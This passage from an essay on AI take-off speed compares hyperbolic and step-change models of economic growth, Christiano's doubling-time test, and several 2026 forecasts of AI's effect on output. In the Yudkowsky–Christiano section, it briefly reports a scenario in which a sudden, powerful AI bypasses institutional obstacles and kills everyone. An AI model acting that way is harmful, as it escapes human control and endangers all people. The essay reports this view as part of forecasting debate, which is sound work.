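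The single-curve reading implies one abrupt change. Growth is now about 3%, while Roodman's curve implies 8.7% for an economy of this size. If slower population growth broke the feedback loop and AI restored it at full strength, growth would move toward the curve's rate rather than resume its climb from 3%. The equation does not determine how quickly growth would recover, because Kremer and Roodman did not design it for a loop that breaks and restarts.

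Even an instant return to the curve would pass the test today. Growth would start at 8.7% a year, and the first four-year doubling would begin about eight years after the return, while the first one-year doubling would begin about eighteen years after it. The economy would skip the four-year doubling only if it were about 17 times its present size when it rejoined the curve, and growing that large would take more than ninety years at 3% a year. These figures assume that an AI economy would have the same B and s as the old one, which is doubtful.

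### How large and how sharp the next step might be

Hanson estimates the next growth mode from the size of earlier jumps. He counts three, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, then to farming, then to industry. In his preferred model, each jump cut the doubling time by a factor of about 150 to 240. If the next jump cuts industry's doubling time by one of the same three factors, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

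The three figures agree closely, but they all start from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never achieved. Hanson's other model, the sum of four exponentials, gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A cruder calculation compares farming's doubling time of 909 years with the 23 years that output takes to double at 3% growth. Growth sped up about 40 times, and another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to seven months. Estimates based on past jumps therefore range from nine days to four years, depending on how we describe the industrial economy.

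The length of the transition depends on a separate parameter in Hanson's formula, a, which was 2.4 for the sharp change to farming and 0.094 for the gradual change to industry. The table combines an economy growing at 3% with a new growth mode, and shows how much total output grows in the four years before it first doubles within a single year. A take-off is slow only if output at least doubles over those four years.

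| Doubling time of the new mode | Transition like industry's (a = 0.094) | Transition like farming's (a = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 7 months | 12-fold | 1.3-fold |

Three of the four combinations fail, so step changes make a fast take-off more likely. But a seven-month doubling time with a gradual transition passes easily, with more growth beforehand than on the hyperbola with B at 0.55. So someone who fully accepts the step-change reading could still expect years of warning.

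In Hanson's example of the top-left case, a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% (from 3% to about 3.2%, for example). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. The transition is gradual compared with the doubling times on either side of it, but governments would have about six years to respond after the first faint sign.

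### A small sector that grows fast

Growth can jump without the whole economy changing at once. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano describes an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to total growth, and one or two years later it adds about ten.

At 1% of the economy, the same sector would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, well within normal year-to-year variation. It would take three to seven years to grow from 1% to 10% of the economy. The sector grows steadily throughout, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials, though Christiano favours a single hyperbolic curve.

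Christiano thinks this sort of growth is still unlikely to produce a fast take-off. If the rest of the economy is growing more slowly, a sector has to more than double in a year for the whole economy to double. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* questions the idea that AI would show up in output long before it transformed the economy, and in the discussion of it Christiano works out where the boundary between slow and fast take-off lies.

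Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 200% to 400%. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 as large, so the total was only slightly above human output. AI growth alone almost doubled the total over those four years, and growth in human output completed the doubling. If human output grows by 3% a year, take-off is fast when AI output grows more than 3.2-fold a year.

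Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, and raised his estimate of the chance of a fast take-off from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was for take-offs close to the boundary between slow and fast. The main argument for a slow take-off was that AI and people still need each other's work. This favours a slow take-off because output rises earlier if AI makes human work more productive, and rises more slowly later if human tasks remain a bottleneck. One commenter expected the need for human work to be negligible, and called this a central point of disagreement.

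The ancient population figures have almost no bearing on this exchange. Christiano defends the hyperbolic reading of history but still thinks a fast take-off is about as likely as not, because the speed of take-off depends on how quickly the AI sector grows and how well AI can replace people.

### Has output ever taken off fast?

AI Impacts searched DeLong's output series for past fast take-offs of any length. For each date, the project checked how long output had taken to double and whether it had ever doubled before in at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases:

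- Between 4000 and 3000 BCE, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, output doubled in 6,000 years, and probably had not doubled in 24,000 years before that. The records for the earlier period are sparse, so this case is less certain.

Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but this case just fails to qualify. Although output had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years, it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before it declined.

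The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because growth had already risen enough beforehand that each faster doubling followed one that took less than four times as long. So the best-documented acceleration in history was slow by Christiano's test, whether or not it was a change of regime. This fits Hanson's estimates but doesn't independently support them, since both results come largely from DeLong's series.

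The first precedent is fragile because it depends on one of the suspiciously neat doublings in Kremer's population figures, which DeLong used. If 2 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, which is within the published margins, population would already have more than doubled in the 4,000 years before 4000 BCE, so a slower doubling would have come before the thousand-year one. The second precedent depends on Deevey's assumed densities. History therefore contains one well-documented slow take-off and perhaps one or two fast ones in the period with the worst data.

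### When capability jumps and output does not

Christiano argues for a slow take-off on the grounds that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which should have almost as large an effect on the economy. This argument does not start from growth curves either. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

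Yudkowsky argues that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the brain design that humans have, but have not come close to reaching the moon. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their final aeroplane. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, contained only a small amount of new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for the ability to run an economy, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage. If they succeed, usefulness should rise more steadily than it did in evolution.

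Yudkowsky also sees strong reasons to expect output to stay on trend. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour changes little while approval takes months. A self-driving car adds nothing to output until regulators allow it on the road. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead", because an AI powerful enough to bypass these obstacles arrives before weaker ones have had time to spread. In that case, people could not foresee the change from world output, even if AI capability rose smoothly.

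A less extreme version of this gap between capability and output already exists. Li and colleagues write that in September 2026, OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered a prize for the problem, described it as apparently settled. The next month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and withdrew three the following day after a sign error was found. The world economy grew about 3% that year. Few of these results would raise output soon, even if all are correct.

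Smooth growth in AI software could also look like a jump in world output because it would happen much faster. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, capability starts with a doubling time of about four and a half months. With an exponent of 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the curve easily satisfies B ≤ 2. Yet without delays it reaches its singularity in less than 17 months. World output could not complete a four-year doubling in that time, and might not even have begun to accelerate. Li and colleagues do not offer this as a forecast, and delays in real research would make the process slower.

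This limits what we can learn from Christiano's criterion. It measures when AI affects world output, which depends on adoption and regulation as well as on AI itself. If growth fails the test, the reason could be that AI improved suddenly or that the economy was slow to use it.

### What each reading says about timing

Garfinkel concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that we have less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might otherwise suppose. His conclusion is about the strength of the evidence, so a large further acceleration is still quite possible. Roodman also allows for one, despite his doubts about the single curve. Cold Takes goes further and says that extrapolating from growth modes would probably still give a good chance of explosive growth this century, perhaps with a longer delay.

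A hyperbola predicts a date, however unreliable, from B and the current growth rate. Under the step-change reading, Hanson can get a date only by assuming that some feature of past modes will repeat, and the date depends on which feature he chooses. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of world output as an earlier mode did, his preferred model puts the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072. If he instead counts the doublings of each mode's own contribution to output, he gets 2067, 2075 or 2120. The sum of four exponentials gives dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson considers his timing estimates less reliable than his growth-rate estimates, and two of the preferred model's dates had already passed when he published the paper in 2000.

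It also removes the reason to expect a warning in the output data, because growth can stay at 3% until a new mode is large enough to matter. A comment under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* illustrates how late people might recognise the change. In its hypothetical example, American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. A cautious observer would not agree that a faster mode might have begun until the end of the second doubling, 22 years after the start.

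On this reading, it therefore makes sense to track whatever might become the next growth mode, such as the share of research that AI does or the size of the AI sector, rather than wait for total output to accelerate. This also makes sense on the single-curve reading, because noise could hide the start of the acceleration for a long time.

### What current forecasts assume

Current forecasts of AI's effect range from almost no change in growth to a transformation within two years. Forecasters disagree mostly because they expect different parts of the process to determine how fast it goes.

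The most dramatic forecasts start from AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

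Their largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They extended recent trends in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028.

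None of this depends on whether past growth was hyperbolic. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's previous update, relied on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, not on world output. Forecasts of this kind respond to events much faster than a growth model does, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Either AI research changed very quickly or the model was badly wrong about it, and the new dates rest partly on a version of the same model. At the lower end of METR's wide range, though, most of the surprise disappears.

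In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to set the pace. They agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, including research.

Their main example is medicine, where AI may greatly speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They treat such obstacles as things to study and reform, and do not assume that today's delays are permanent. If they are right, output will rise more gradually than AI capability, and a jump in AI research need not produce a jump in growth.

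The two forecasts differ about AI research, but they are partly about different quantities. Lifland and colleagues could be right about capability and Kapoor and colleagues about output if AI overtook the best human researchers in 2027 but hospitals, builders and governments took decades to change. They disagree most about whether AI that capable could find ways around the slow institutions, which is also where Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect output to rise gradually.

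Many economists expect much smaller effects. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates from 2024 of how much AI would add to yearly growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief put it at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points, Aghion and Bunel at 0.68 to 1.3, and a Bank for International Settlements study by Aldasoro and colleagues at 2.5. Even the highest of these would leave world growth below 6%, while a four-year doubling requires 19%. There would then be no take-off for Christiano's test to classify.

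Some scenarios with much faster growth would meet neither half of the test. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models an "intelligence explosion" in which growth rises in a straight line from about 2% a year in 2026 to 18% in 2045 and then stays there. At 18%, output doubles every 4.2 years, so it would never double within four years, let alone one. Growth would rise smoothly, which people associate with the single curve, but settle at a new constant rate, which they associate with step changes.
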